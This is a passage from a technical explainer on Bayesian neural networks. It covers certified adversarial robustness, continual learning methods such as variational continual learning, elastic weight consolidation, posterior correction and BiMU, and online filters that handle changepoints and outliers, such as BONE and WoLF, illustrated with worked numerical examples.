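The effect of finite sampling is easy to calculate in a linear model. Suppose the score favours the correct class by 2, and 3,000 pixels that never varied in training have weights with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of 0.08. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8/255 can lower the score of one sampled network by $3{,}000\times 0.031\times 0.08$, or about 7.5. Averaging the scores of ten networks reduces this to about 2.4, which is still enough to change the answer. With 1,000 networks, it is 0.24. The average gradient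 shrinks as the number of networks grows, but many attacks use only its sign, which doesn't depend on its size.

With finite training data, the network does not fit perfectly everywhere between its examples, so the loss usually still has some slope along the directions in which those examples vary. Drawing more samples from the posterior cannot fix this.

### Certifying a Bayesian average

Because the theorem does not protect real networks, an operator who needs a guarantee has to calculate one. Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Wicker and colleagues that trains Bayesian networks with guaranteed robustness to adversarial examples. Any such guarantee must cover many weight settings at once. Suppose a set of settings contains a share $P$ of the posterior probability, and each of them gives the correct class a probability of at least $q$ under every permitted perturbation. The average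 then satisfies

$$p(y\mid x+\delta,D)\ \ge\ P\,q\qquad\text{for every }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

and no perturbation can change the answer if $Pq$ is above one half.

One way to find such a set is to allow each weight a range around its mean and carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network. For example, a weight between 0.6 and 1.4 and an input between 0.9 and 1.1 give a product between 0.54 and 1.54. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so this works best for small networks and small perturbations. Larger networks also need wider weight ranges. If the weights have independent Gaussian posteriors, ranges of four standard deviations either side of the mean contain all the weights of a 1,000-weight network with a probability of 94%. For the 25 million weights of ResNet-50, a similar probability requires about six standard deviations.

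Randomised smoothing avoids these ranges and also works for a Bayesian average, but it requires many passes through the network. Certifying one image with 1,000 noisy copies and ten weight samples per copy takes 10,000 passes.

The calculation with ranges suits a system that keeps updating its posterior, because $q$ depends on the ranges and not on the posterior. After an update, the operator can keep $q$ and recalculate only $P$, which is quick for independent Gaussians. Suppose $q$ is 0.7 for the 1,000-weight network, which gives a bound of 0.66 before the update. If the update moves every mean by half a standard deviation and leaves the spreads unchanged, $P$ falls from 0.94 to 0.79 and the bound falls to 0.55, so the guarantee still holds. If it moves every mean by a full standard deviation, $P$ falls to 0.26 and the operator has to certify the image again with new ranges.

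## Learning from a labelled stream by updating the posterior

To recalculate a guarantee after an update, an operator needs an updated posterior. Bayes' rule gives this exactly for a single unknown number, but a network requires a new approximation for each new set of labelled data, and the errors in one approximation carry over into the next.

### Exact updating of an unknown mean

Suppose a sensor measures a fixed quantity $\theta$, and each reading $y_t$ equals $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The prior for $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The update is simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Every reading adds 1 to the precision, and the new mean $m_t$ is a weighted average of the old mean and the reading:

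$$\frac{1}{v_t}=\frac{1}{v_{t-1}}+1,\qquad m_t=v_t\left(\frac{m_{t-1}}{v_{t-1}}+y_t\right)$$

After 99 readings the precision is 100, so the posterior variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by 100. If the readings average 2, it is 1.98, because the prior has the same effect as one extra reading of 0.

Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the 99 readings would give the same posterior in reverse order or as a single batch. The first reading has as much weight as the last. As with the coin flips, the system can discard the readings without forgetting anything.

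The 100th reading moves the mean only 1/101 of the way toward that reading, and the 10,000th only 1/10,001. These shrinking updates are correct as long as $\theta$ is fixed.

### How training overwrites what a network has learned

Ordinary training on new data lowers the loss on those data and takes no account of earlier ones. It will change a weight that an earlier task depended on if the change helps with the new task, and accuracy on the earlier task can then collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, describes a common measure of it, backward transfer. If $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, then after $m$ tasks

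$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\big(A_{m,j}-A_{j,j}\big)$$

If a network scored 95% on each earlier task just after learning it and now scores 60% on each, its backward transfer is −35 percentage points. Freezing the weights would keep backward transfer at zero but would also stop learning. The balance between keeping old knowledge and acquiring new knowledge is called the stability–plasticity trade-off.

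Variational continual learning, which Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, introduced, uses the posterior to decide which weights may change. The method fits an approximation $q_{t-1}$ to the posterior from past data and then uses it as the prior for the next dataset, $D_t$. It looks for the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E_q\big[-\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\big]+\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)$$

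The first term is the expected loss on the new data, and the second penalises any departure from the old posterior. If both distributions consist of independent Gaussians, the penalty for a single weight is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the posterior from the old data gives a weight a standard deviation of 0.01. Moving the weight's mean by 0.1 then adds 50 to the objective. If the standard deviation were 1, the same move would add only 0.005. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes the weights that earlier tasks left uncertain.

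### Elastic weight consolidation as a special case

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, follows from the same objective if one gives up the distribution over the new weights and looks for a single setting $\theta$. The expected loss becomes the ordinary loss. The only part of the penalty that still depends on the new weights is the squared distance from the old ones:

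$$-\log p(D_t\mid\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the precision of weight $i$ after the old data. To estimate it, the method takes a Laplace approximation, ignores the correlations between weights, and replaces the curvature with squared derivatives:

$$F_i=\sum_n\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

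A weight whose derivative is about 0.1 on each of 10,000 images gets a precision of 100, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Bayes' rule would set $\lambda$ to 1, but developers usually tune it. This is awkward on a stream because they have to choose it before they see the later tasks. The method also keeps only one network, so it can't average predictions over plausible weights as variational continual learning does.

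### What independent weights leave out

Both methods usually treat the weights as independent, and this alone can cause forgetting. It can happen in the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with a standard normal prior on each weight and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Task B comes next and also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 2. The weights $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0$ fit both examples.

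After task A, each weight has a posterior mean of 0.995. The data have determined the sum of the weights but barely constrained their difference. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this, so each weight gets a precision of 101, as if the data had determined each one separately. The table shows the result of learning task B next.

| What the system keeps from task A | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Prediction on A (target 2) | Prediction on B (target 2) |
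|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.980 | 0.019 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Independent Gaussians | 1.495 | 0.995 | 2.49 | 1.50 |
| Only the trained weights | 2.000 | 0.995 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

With the exact posterior, $w_2$ falls as $w_1$ rises, and the model fits both tasks. When independent Gaussians approximate the posterior, $w_2$ stays where it was and the penalty limits how far $w_1$ rises, so the model forgets part of task A and doesn't learn task B properly.

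Elastic weight consolidation would give almost the same result if it used the true curvature, which is 100 for each weight. Its squared-derivative formula gives only about 1 here, because the model already fits the example so well that the derivative has nearly vanished. A larger $\lambda$ could compensate, which may be partly why developers need to tune it.

### Khan's posterior correction

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, works out exactly what such methods leave out. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on old example $i$, and let $\hat\ell_i(\theta)$ be the approximation of that loss stored in the old posterior, so that

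$$q_t(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t}e^{-\hat\ell_i(\theta)}$$

Training on all the data at once would minimise the sum of the expected losses on every example plus the divergence from the original prior. Substituting the formula for $q_t$ turns this into

$$q_{t+1}=\arg\min_q\ \underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\ell_{t+1}]+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t)}_{\text{variational continual learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb E_q\big[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\big]}_{\text{correction}}$$

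The correction adds up, over all past examples, the gap between the true loss and its stored approximation. (Khan also includes a term for priors that the approximation cannot represent exactly.) With the correction, the update gives the same distribution as retraining on all the data, within the developer's chosen family of distributions.

In the two-weight example, the stored approximation misses only the interaction between the weights, and the correction is

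$$100\,(w_1-0.995)(w_2-0.995)$$

This term is negative when one weight rises and the other falls, so it offsets the penalty for lowering $w_2$ while raising $w_1$. Updating the independent Gaussians with it brings their means to the exact answer of 1.980 and 0.019.

A system can calculate the correction only if it can still evaluate old losses, and the simplest way to do so is to store some old examples and train on them again. This is replay, which many developers already used for practical reasons. A related technique, prediction matching, follows from a cruder approximation, a Gaussian whose spread never changes. The stored version of each loss is then a straight line in the weights. For a linear model with squared error, the correction works out as

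$$\ell_i(\theta)-\hat\ell_i(\theta)=\tfrac12\big(x_i^\top\theta-x_i^\top m_t\big)^2+\text{constant}$$

The label has cancelled out, so the system can protect what the old model learned from this example using only the input and the old model's prediction for it. It does this by penalising the new model for predicting something different.

In a neural network, there is a further term, equal to the old model's error on the example multiplied by how far the network departs from a linear function of its weights. The error is 0.1 if the old model gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 if it gave 0.2. Matching the old model's predictions is therefore nearly sufficient where that model was right, but it can preserve old mistakes. Khan suggests replaying the true labels of badly predicted examples and matching predictions on a separate set of examples.

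The correction also shrinks as the posterior approximation improves. In the first example above, the correction must account for all the curvature if the approximation is a straight line, only the interaction between parameters if it is a set of independent Gaussians, and nothing if it is a full Gaussian. The sensor needed no correction because its Gaussian posterior was exact. For a large network, however, a full Gaussian takes far too much memory, and storing examples usually takes less.

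The complete correction requires every past example, the same data as retraining, so a system with limited memory can keep only a sample, chosen before anyone knows what the system will learn next. A hospital may not be allowed to keep old patient records at all. The paper is purely theoretical, but it cites Daxberger and colleagues (2023), who combined weight penalties, prediction matching and replay and got good results on ImageNet.

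### Evidence against the simple recipe

Early results for variational continual learning were encouraging. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a network learned ten versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. At the end, variational continual learning averaged 90% accuracy over all ten, compared with 84% for elastic weight consolidation and 86% for synaptic intelligence, a similar method that scores each weight's importance during training. Storing 200 examples per task raised the average to 93%, and storing 5,000 raised it to 95.5%.

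Another test split the ten digits into five pairs, which arrived one after another. Variational continual learning scored 97.0%, elastic weight consolidation 63.1% and synaptic intelligence 98.9%. But these networks had a separate output layer for each pair and were given the correct pair for each test image. A network could therefore score 100% without being able to distinguish digits from different pairs, such as 1 and 7.

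In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) removed this help and made the network choose among all ten digits. Variational continual learning then scored 33.0%. A network that classified only the newest pair correctly would have scored 20%. Storing 200 examples per task raised the average to 53.0%, though scores varied widely between runs. They conclude that the separate output layers, rather than the posterior, had preserved most of the old knowledge.

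Kessler and colleagues tested whether this forgetting happens because independent Gaussians approximate the posterior poorly. They trained a small network with ten hidden units on five simple two-class tasks in sequence. After each task, they drew samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them, and used the mixture as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot, and the results were not much better than with independent Gaussians. The same network classified every test point correctly when it trained on all five tasks together, so weights that suit all five tasks did exist.

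They attribute the failure to the fitted mixture. Its samples predicted the current task as well as the original samples did, but it was a poor prior for the next task because it gave too little probability to regions of weight space that the next task needed. This seems plausible, because those regions may contain few or none of the original samples. Among 1,000 samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian, for instance, there is only about a 6% chance that any lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, so it is hard to estimate the density there from the samples.

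This experiment does not show that exact Bayesian updating would forget. Kessler and colleagues give a separate example in which even exact updating produces poor results because the model assumes one fixed value, as the model of the replaced coin did. The model receives 110 readings centred on −1, then 110 centred on 1. With the variances used for the sensor, the posterior mean ends near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and is wrong for both tasks. With 20 readings from the first group and 200 from the second, the mean ends near 0.81, so performance on the first task suffers more. The posterior still contains all the information about the overall average, but neither task needs that average.

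A model with a separate mean for each task would avoid the problem, but building one requires knowing that there are two tasks. Kessler and colleagues point out that confirming a model suits every task takes data from all of them, which a system learning from a stream does not have in advance.

They also state that Bayesian methods which penalise changes in weights have been less accurate than replay on image benchmarks. Their alternative, ProtoCL, stores 200 examples per task. It trains an ordinary network to turn each image into a list of numbers and applies exact Bayesian updating only to the average list for each class. ProtoCL scored 93.7% on the ten digits, and a method that penalises changes in predictions scored 92.9% with as many stored examples. One Bayesian method without stored examples scored 85.5% on the digits but only 43.7% on a similar test with images of clothing. These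 results fit Khan's theory, since the best methods either replay old examples or constrain the network's predictions on them.

ProtoCL was less successful on photographs than on digits, however. It reached only 55.8% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 24.0% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting, continual learning can fail through *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new tasks, even if it doesn't have to remember the old ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) shows that this loss can be severe on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet. Its proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, selectively resets parts of the network throughout training, in addition to taking ordinary gradient steps.

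Penalties that protect old knowledge can make this worse. Precision grows with every reading in the sensor example, and the precision of a Bayesian network's weights grows in the same way on a long stream. The posterior eventually becomes so narrow that no realistic amount of new data can move it. Networks sampled from it then also lose the disagreement that could have helped detect unfamiliar inputs.

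### A binary network with limited memory

Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, address this rigidity in networks small enough for battery-powered devices. Every weight is either −1 or +1, which makes the arithmetic very cheap. The posterior for each weight depends on one number, $\lambda$:

$$p(w=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\lambda}}$$

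At $\lambda=0$ the two values are equally likely, while at $\lambda=3$ the weight is +1 with a probability of 99.8%. As evidence accumulates, $\lambda$ tends to grow until the weight is practically fixed. The method, called BiMU, counteracts this by adding a pull towards the original prior:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[-\log p(D_t\mid w)\big]+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)+\frac1N\,\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)$$

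If the new data do not affect a weight, minimising this objective moves $\lambda$ a fraction $1/N$ of the way back to its prior value, so old evidence fades over roughly $N$ updates. In practice, BiMU uses an approximate update in which the pull towards the prior is strongest for uncertain weights and very weak for nearly certain ones.

"Metaplastic" means that the step size depends on the weight's current state. BiMU takes larger steps when new data support a weight's current sign than when they oppose it. With a maximum step size of 1 and a gradient of size 1, a weight at $\lambda=3$ has a step size of 0.98 in the supporting direction and 0.20 in the opposing one. A single opposing example therefore changes the weight only slightly, but persistent evidence can still reverse its sign.

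Cottart and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on 1,000 shuffled versions of MNIST, showing each image once and storing none. The table gives accuracy after a single task, average accuracy on the last five tasks after the full sequence, and how well the network's uncertainty distinguished MNIST digits from images of clothing. BayesBiNN is an earlier Bayesian method for binary weights, and MESU applies the same limited-memory idea to ordinary weights.

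| Method | Weights | After one task | Last five of 1,000 | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | Binary | 94.7% | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| BayesBiNN | Binary | 93.2% | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| MESU | Real-valued | 96.1% | 91.7% | 0.95 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (online version) | Real-valued | 96.1% | 81.8% | 0.66 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Real-valued | 95.6% | 74.4% | 0.66 |
| Ordinary training | Real-valued | 96.0% | 66.6% | 0.87 |

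BayesBiNN shows the harm of accumulating evidence without limit. It learned one task almost as well as BiMU, but by the end it had become rigid, and its uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones hardly better than chance. BiMU's step-size rule probably contributes to the difference, along with its fading memory. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, BiMU scored 83.7% against 67.9% for BayesBiNN even when $N$ was set to 100,000, which makes BiMU forget very little.

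Accuracy on the last five tasks measures whether a network can still learn and retain recent knowledge, but not whether it remembers the first task, which BiMU lets fade by design. Such forgetting suits a device whose surroundings change permanently, but not a medical model that must still recognise a rare disease after years without a case. The comparison included no replay method, so it can't show whether BiMU would outperform replaying a small store of old examples.

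BiMU's advantage was much smaller on OpenLORIS, a set of images of household objects under changing light, clutter and other disturbances. The model learned 12 tasks in sequence, training only its final layer on features from a fixed network. BiMU scored 90.6% and ordinary training 88.0%. When the layer received only 1,024 of the 25,088 features, BiMU scored 73.6%, ahead of ordinary training at 62.3% but behind elastic weight consolidation at 75.7% and MESU at 80.8%.

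### Using disagreement to choose labels

BiMU can also choose which labels to request as inputs arrive. It draws ten binary networks from the posterior and classifies the input with each. The variation ratio is the share of networks whose answer differs from the most common one, so if seven of the ten give the same answer, the ratio is 0.3. If the ratio reaches a fixed threshold, the system requests the label and updates its weights. Otherwise it skips the input, which saves labelling effort and computation.

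Cottart and colleagues removed many images of the rarer objects from OpenLORIS. On this version, BiMU reached 88.7% using 3.1% of the labels, compared with 87.8% when learning from every label. On a collection of animal photographs with very uneven class sizes, it reached 84.5% with 11% of the labels and 87.1% with 18%, compared with 86.3% with all of them.

Fewer labels can give better results here because the streams are unbalanced. Most skipped images belong to common classes that the network already recognises, so the updates concentrate on the rare classes. At the 11% budget, accuracy on the rare animals was 41 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen labels. The saving in labels would probably be smaller on a balanced stream, or compared with a method that gave rare classes more weight.

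How well choosing by disagreement worked also depended on the quality of the posterior. With BayesBiNN, choosing animal photographs this way was often no better than choosing them at random. Other studies of active learning have also found mixed results.

The system calculates the variation ratio before it sees the label, so it can miss a concept shift, just as mutual information can, and then never request the label that would reveal the mistake. Cottart and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a score that compares the sampled predictions with the true label, but it requires a label for every input. A precaution that needs fewer labels would be to request them for a small random share of inputs, whether or not the sampled predictions agree. On a stream of 1,000 patients a day, a 1% share gives ten labels a day, which is enough to notice a large rise in errors within a week or two, but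 not a small one.

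## Telling a real change from a bad data point

A large error on a newly labelled example may mean that the world has changed or that the label is wrong. A system should learn quickly in the first case and hardly at all in the second, but a single example can look the same in both.

### A jump after 99 steady readings

Suppose the 99 sensor readings from the earlier example averaged 0. The posterior mean is then 0, with a precision of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Now the true value jumps to 5. Ignoring noise, the next reading is 5 and moves the estimate by 5/101, or about 0.05. After $n$ such readings, the estimate $m$ and its standard deviation $s$ are

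$$m=\frac{5n}{100+n},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{100+n}}$$

The estimate takes 100 readings to move halfway to the true value. Its error is then 2.5 and its standard deviation 0.07, so the true value is about 35 reported standard deviations away. Bringing it within two standard deviations would take about 62,400 readings. As with the replaced coin, the model assumes the value is constant, so each reading reduces the stated uncertainty whether or not it agrees with the estimate.

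### Forgetting at a fixed rate

The simplest repair multiplies the old precision by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ before adding the new reading:

$$p_t=\lambda p_{t-1}+1,\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{1}{p_t}\,(y_t-m_{t-1})$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, the precision levels off at 20, because $0.95\times 20+1=20$. The gain, the share of each error that the filter corrects, settles at 1/20, or 0.05. After the jump, the estimate gets halfway in about 14 readings instead of 100. The filter is still overconfident at that point, because the error is 11 times the reported standard deviation, which stays at 0.22.

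The drawback is extra noise when nothing changes. With a gain of $g$, the estimate's random error on a stable stream has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{g/(2-g)}$, which is 0.16 here however long the stream lasts. Exact updating would reduce it to 0.01 after 10,000 readings. The last column of the table shows the effect of a single corrupted reading of 50 when the true value is 0.

| Forgetting factor | Gain | Readings to get halfway | Random error on a stable stream | Shift from one reading of 50 |
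|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.33 | 10 |

Forgetting of this kind is a special case of the Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm from 1960, which alternates between widening the posterior to allow for change and updating it on a new reading. A factor of 0.95 widens the posterior as much as if the true value typically drifted by 0.05 between readings. A jump of 5 is about 100 times larger, so the model of change is still wrong, though less harmful.

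### Five choices behind every adapting filter

Researchers in different fields have separately developed many methods that widen the posterior, reset it or pull it back towards the original prior. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes them all with one scheme, called BONE, in which the developer makes three modelling choices and two algorithmic ones.

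The first modelling choice is a model $h(\theta,x)$ that predicts the output, such as a neural network, together with a loss $\ell$. The second is an auxiliary variable $\psi$ that represents how the data are changing, for example the time since the last change. The third is a rule for the prior $\pi_t(\theta;\psi)$ that the system should use at each step, given $\psi$ and the past data. For each possible value of $\psi$, the system then computes

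$$q_t(\theta;\psi)\propto \pi_t(\theta;\psi)\,\exp\!\big(-\ell(y_t;\theta,x_t)\big)$$

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. Other losses are allowed too, and the method is then called generalised Bayes.

One algorithmic choice is how to compute or approximate $q_t$. The other is how to calculate the weight $\nu_t(\psi)$ of each value of $\psi$. The prediction is a weighted average:

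$$\hat y_{t+1}=\sum_{\psi}\nu_t(\psi)\int h(\theta,x_{t+1})\,q_t(\theta;\psi)\,d\theta$$

Exact updating and the forgetting filter both have a constant $\psi$. Exact updating uses the old posterior as the prior, and the forgetting filter uses a widened version of that posterior.

### One step with run length

In a changepoint model, $\psi$ is the run length, the number of steps since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or returns to zero. The developer sets the probability that it returns to zero, called the hazard rate, which is 0.01 in this example. When the run length returns to zero, the system replaces its posterior with the original prior.

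Suppose the system is sure that nothing changed during the first 99 readings, and the next one is 5. If nothing has changed now either, the system expects a reading near 0 with a variance of 1.01, and the probability density at 5 is 0.0000017. If a change has just happened, the expected reading comes from the original prior, with mean 0 and variance 2, and the density at 5 is 0.00054. Bayes' rule combines these densities with the hazard rate:

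$$\Pr(\text{change})=\frac{0.01\times 0.00054}{0.01\times 0.00054+0.99\times 0.0000017}\approx 0.77$$

The estimate would be 2.5 if a change had occurred, halfway between the prior mean and the reading, and 0.05 if it had not. The weighted average of the two is about 1.9, so the estimate moves further in one step than the forgetting filter's does in nine. A second reading of 5 makes it almost certain that a change occurred at the first.

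The result depends heavily on the hazard rate. With a rate of 0.001, after the first reading the probability of a change would be 25% instead of 77%. Computing time is also a problem because each step adds a possible run length. In practice, developers keep only the $K$ most probable run lengths, often just one.

### Which method won on which kind of change

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared several methods built from these parts. The "added variance" method widens the posterior by a fixed amount at every step. The "learned forgetting" method pulls the posterior towards the original prior at a rate estimated from the data, and the "reset" method is the changepoint model just described. They also proposed a hybrid of the last two methods, which keeps a single run length and estimates the probability that the current run has continued. If that probability is above a threshold, the hybrid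 blends the old posterior with the original prior. Otherwise, it resets completely.

| Task | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly electricity demand, 2017–2020 | Gradual shifts and the Covid-19 lockdown | Hybrid had the lowest error |
| Classification with a rotating boundary | Gradual | Hybrid best, reset clearly worse |
| Classification with drift and a 1% chance of a jump at each step | Both | Reset worst with one run length, but best with enough of them |
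| Curves made of joined segments | Abrupt | Hybrid predicted best but missed most changes |

The electricity test shows how a changepoint model can miss a change that matters. Before the lockdown in March 2020, demand followed a strong daily cycle, and the reset method restarted about twice a day. Demand then became flatter, and the method stopped resetting because it no longer detected changes. As a result, it adapted slowly to the new pattern. The added-variance method and the hybrid recovered fastest.

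Keeping more run lengths helped the reset method in both classification tests. With more than three, it outperformed the hybrid on the stream with drift and jumps, but used more memory. On the steadily rotating boundary, it remained worse than the hybrid however many it kept, probably because the boundary moved within every block of data.

In the last test, a third changepoint method found roughly the correct number of breaks but predicted the curves less accurately than the hybrid. An operator therefore can't use a system's prediction error to judge whether its change alarms are reliable. The researchers developed the hybrid themselves, and these comparisons measure prediction errors and detected changes, not calibration. In the electricity test, the networks predicted with a single best setting of the weights, so that result provides little evidence about the value of averaging over a posterior.

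### What one bad reading does

Faster adaptation makes bad data more harmful. If the true value is still 0 and a fault produces a reading of 50, exact updating moves the estimate by 0.5. The forgetting filter, with its gain of 0.05, moves it by 2.5. About half of that error remains after 14 correct readings. The forgetting filter's reported standard deviation stays at 0.22, because in a Kalman filter it does not depend on the values of the readings.

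The changepoint model does much worse. A reading of 50 is so improbable without a change that the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a change, and its estimate jumps to 25. The next normal reading looks like a second change and brings the estimate back to 0. But the model has discarded the information from all 99 earlier readings, so its standard deviation has risen from 0.1 to 0.7.

### Giving surprising readings less weight

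Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, propose to reduce the weight of each reading according to how much it differs from the prediction. They call the method the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. It multiplies the usual loss by a weight $w^2$ between 0 and 1, which for a single number can be

$$w^2=\frac{1}{1+(y_t-\hat y_t)^2/c^2}$$

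Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted reading and $c$ sets how large an error the filter tolerates. A weight of 0.4 makes the reading count as 0.4 of an ordinary one. For Gaussian noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by $w^2$, so the update remains a simple formula:

$$p_t=\lambda p_{t-1}+w^2,\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{w^2}{p_t}\,(y_t-m_{t-1})$$

With $c=4$, a reading of 50 has a weight of $1/(1+2500/16)$, or 0.0064. It moves the estimate by 0.017 instead of 2.5. A reading with a smaller weight also adds less precision, so the posterior ends up slightly wider than after an ordinary one.

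Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a single reading can have only a limited effect on WoLF's posterior, as long as the weight $w$ falls fast enough to keep $w^2$ times the reading bounded. They measure the effect by the KL divergence between the posterior with a corrupted reading and the posterior with the correct one. For the ordinary forgetting filter with a gain of 0.05, this divergence is $d^2/40$, where $d$ is the size of the corruption, so it grows without limit. In the sensor example, no reading can move WoLF's estimate by more than about 0.10. An error of about 4 causes the largest shift, and larger errors have less and less effect.

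A simpler version gives a reading full weight if its error is below a threshold and no weight otherwise. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) recommends this kind of filter if outliers carry no information about the true value.

### Speed and accuracy of the robust filter

Duran-Martin and colleagues first tested WoLF on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, and they corrupted the position readings in two ways. One version had noise with very frequent extreme values, and the other doubled the expected position in 5% of readings. WoLF tracked the object well in both versions. Of two earlier robust filters, one succeeded only with the doubled readings and the other with neither. WoLF also ran as fast as the Kalman filter in both versions, while the earlier filters, which repeat their calculations several times for each reading, took 1.2 to 5.3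 times as long.

*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) also compares WoLF with a particle filter, which represents the posterior with many weighted samples. The particle filter was about as accurate as WoLF but needed much more computation.

One can train a neural network this way by treating its weights as the unknown quantity and linearising the network, as linearised Laplace does. Duran-Martin and colleagues trained small networks on nine tabular datasets after replacing 10% of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50. Two versions of WoLF were the only methods both faster and more accurate than an online form of ordinary gradient training. A Kalman filter without protection against outliers had much larger errors.

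These networks had only 141 to 401 weights. Update time grows with the cube of the number of weights, so a network ten times as large needs about a thousand times the computation per update. Duran-Martin also develops approximations for larger networks, such as updating the weights only within a small subspace.

The threshold $c$ is also hard to choose. In the tracking simulation, the researchers chose it on the first trial by minimising the error against the object's true position, which an operator normally wouldn't know. In a simulation of the atmosphere, WoLF was less sensitive to this choice than an older method that caps large errors at the threshold instead of giving them less weight.

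### Why robustness slows adaptation

The weight depends only on the size of the error, so WoLF also gives less weight to readings that are correct but surprising. After the true value jumps from 0 to 5, the first new reading has a weight of 0.39. The table compares the forgetting filter with and without WoLF's weights, again ignoring noise and with $\lambda=0.95$ and $c=4$.

| | Forgetting only | With WoLF's weights |
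|---|---|---|
| Shift from one bad reading of 50 | 2.5 | 0.017 |
| Shift from the first reading after a jump to 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Readings to get halfway after a jump to 5 | 14 | 21 |
| Readings to get halfway after a lasting jump to 50 | 14 | More than 80 |

The larger the real change, the longer WoLF takes to adapt to it. Forgetting shortens the delay by steadily reducing the old precision. Without forgetting, a filter that started with a precision of 100 would need about 7,900 readings to get halfway to 50.

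A filter that rejects readings can get stuck at an old value. Suppose the true value jumps from 0 to 10, and the filter ignores any reading that differs from its estimate by more than four standard deviations of the sensor noise. It will reject almost every new reading, and its estimate will stay at 0. If it instead compares the difference with its total uncertainty, which grows while it rejects readings, it will reject about 90 readings, then accept one and move its estimate 84% of the way to that reading.

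Statisticians have long distinguished these two kinds of surprise. An additive outlier affects one reading and leaves the true value alone, while an innovation outlier changes the true value and so affects all later readings. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (2010) describes the goals of handling each kind as "different and competing". In a simulation in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012), a filter designed for lasting changes followed them almost immediately, while the ordinary Kalman filter lagged. A different filter, designed for isolated spikes, was unaffected by them, though they did affect the ordinary filter.

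Choosing the wrong design can be worse than choosing neither. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) points out that filters built to resist bad readings adapt even less than the ordinary Kalman filter when the true value changes. Duran-Martin and colleagues likewise say that WoLF does not solve the problem of changes in the underlying state. For a classifier, the surprising observation would be a label that the network considered improbable. In the sepsis example, a robust update would have given the least weight to the patients whose fevers no longer fitted the old pattern, even though those patients were the evidence that the model needed to change.

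### Waiting, and keeping several explanations

A second reading often shows whether the first was a real change or a fault. Suppose 1% of readings are faulty and the true value has a 0.1% probability of jumping at each step. Faulty readings and new true values both come from a wide distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. After one reading of 5, the probability of a fault is about 91% and that of a jump is about 9%, close to the ten-to-one ratio before the reading. The probability that the value jumped at the first reading rises to 99% if the next reading is also 5, and falls below 0.1% if the next reading is 0.

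The second reading can help only if the system has kept both explanations. A filter that keeps a single estimate has to set the size of its adjustment when the first reading arrives, and it can't later revise the weight it gave that reading. Waiting for one more reading is harmless if the sensor reports every second, but a hospital may wait weeks for enough confirmed diagnoses. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* notes that some real changes affect the readings only after a delay, so the first few readings may contain no evidence of them.

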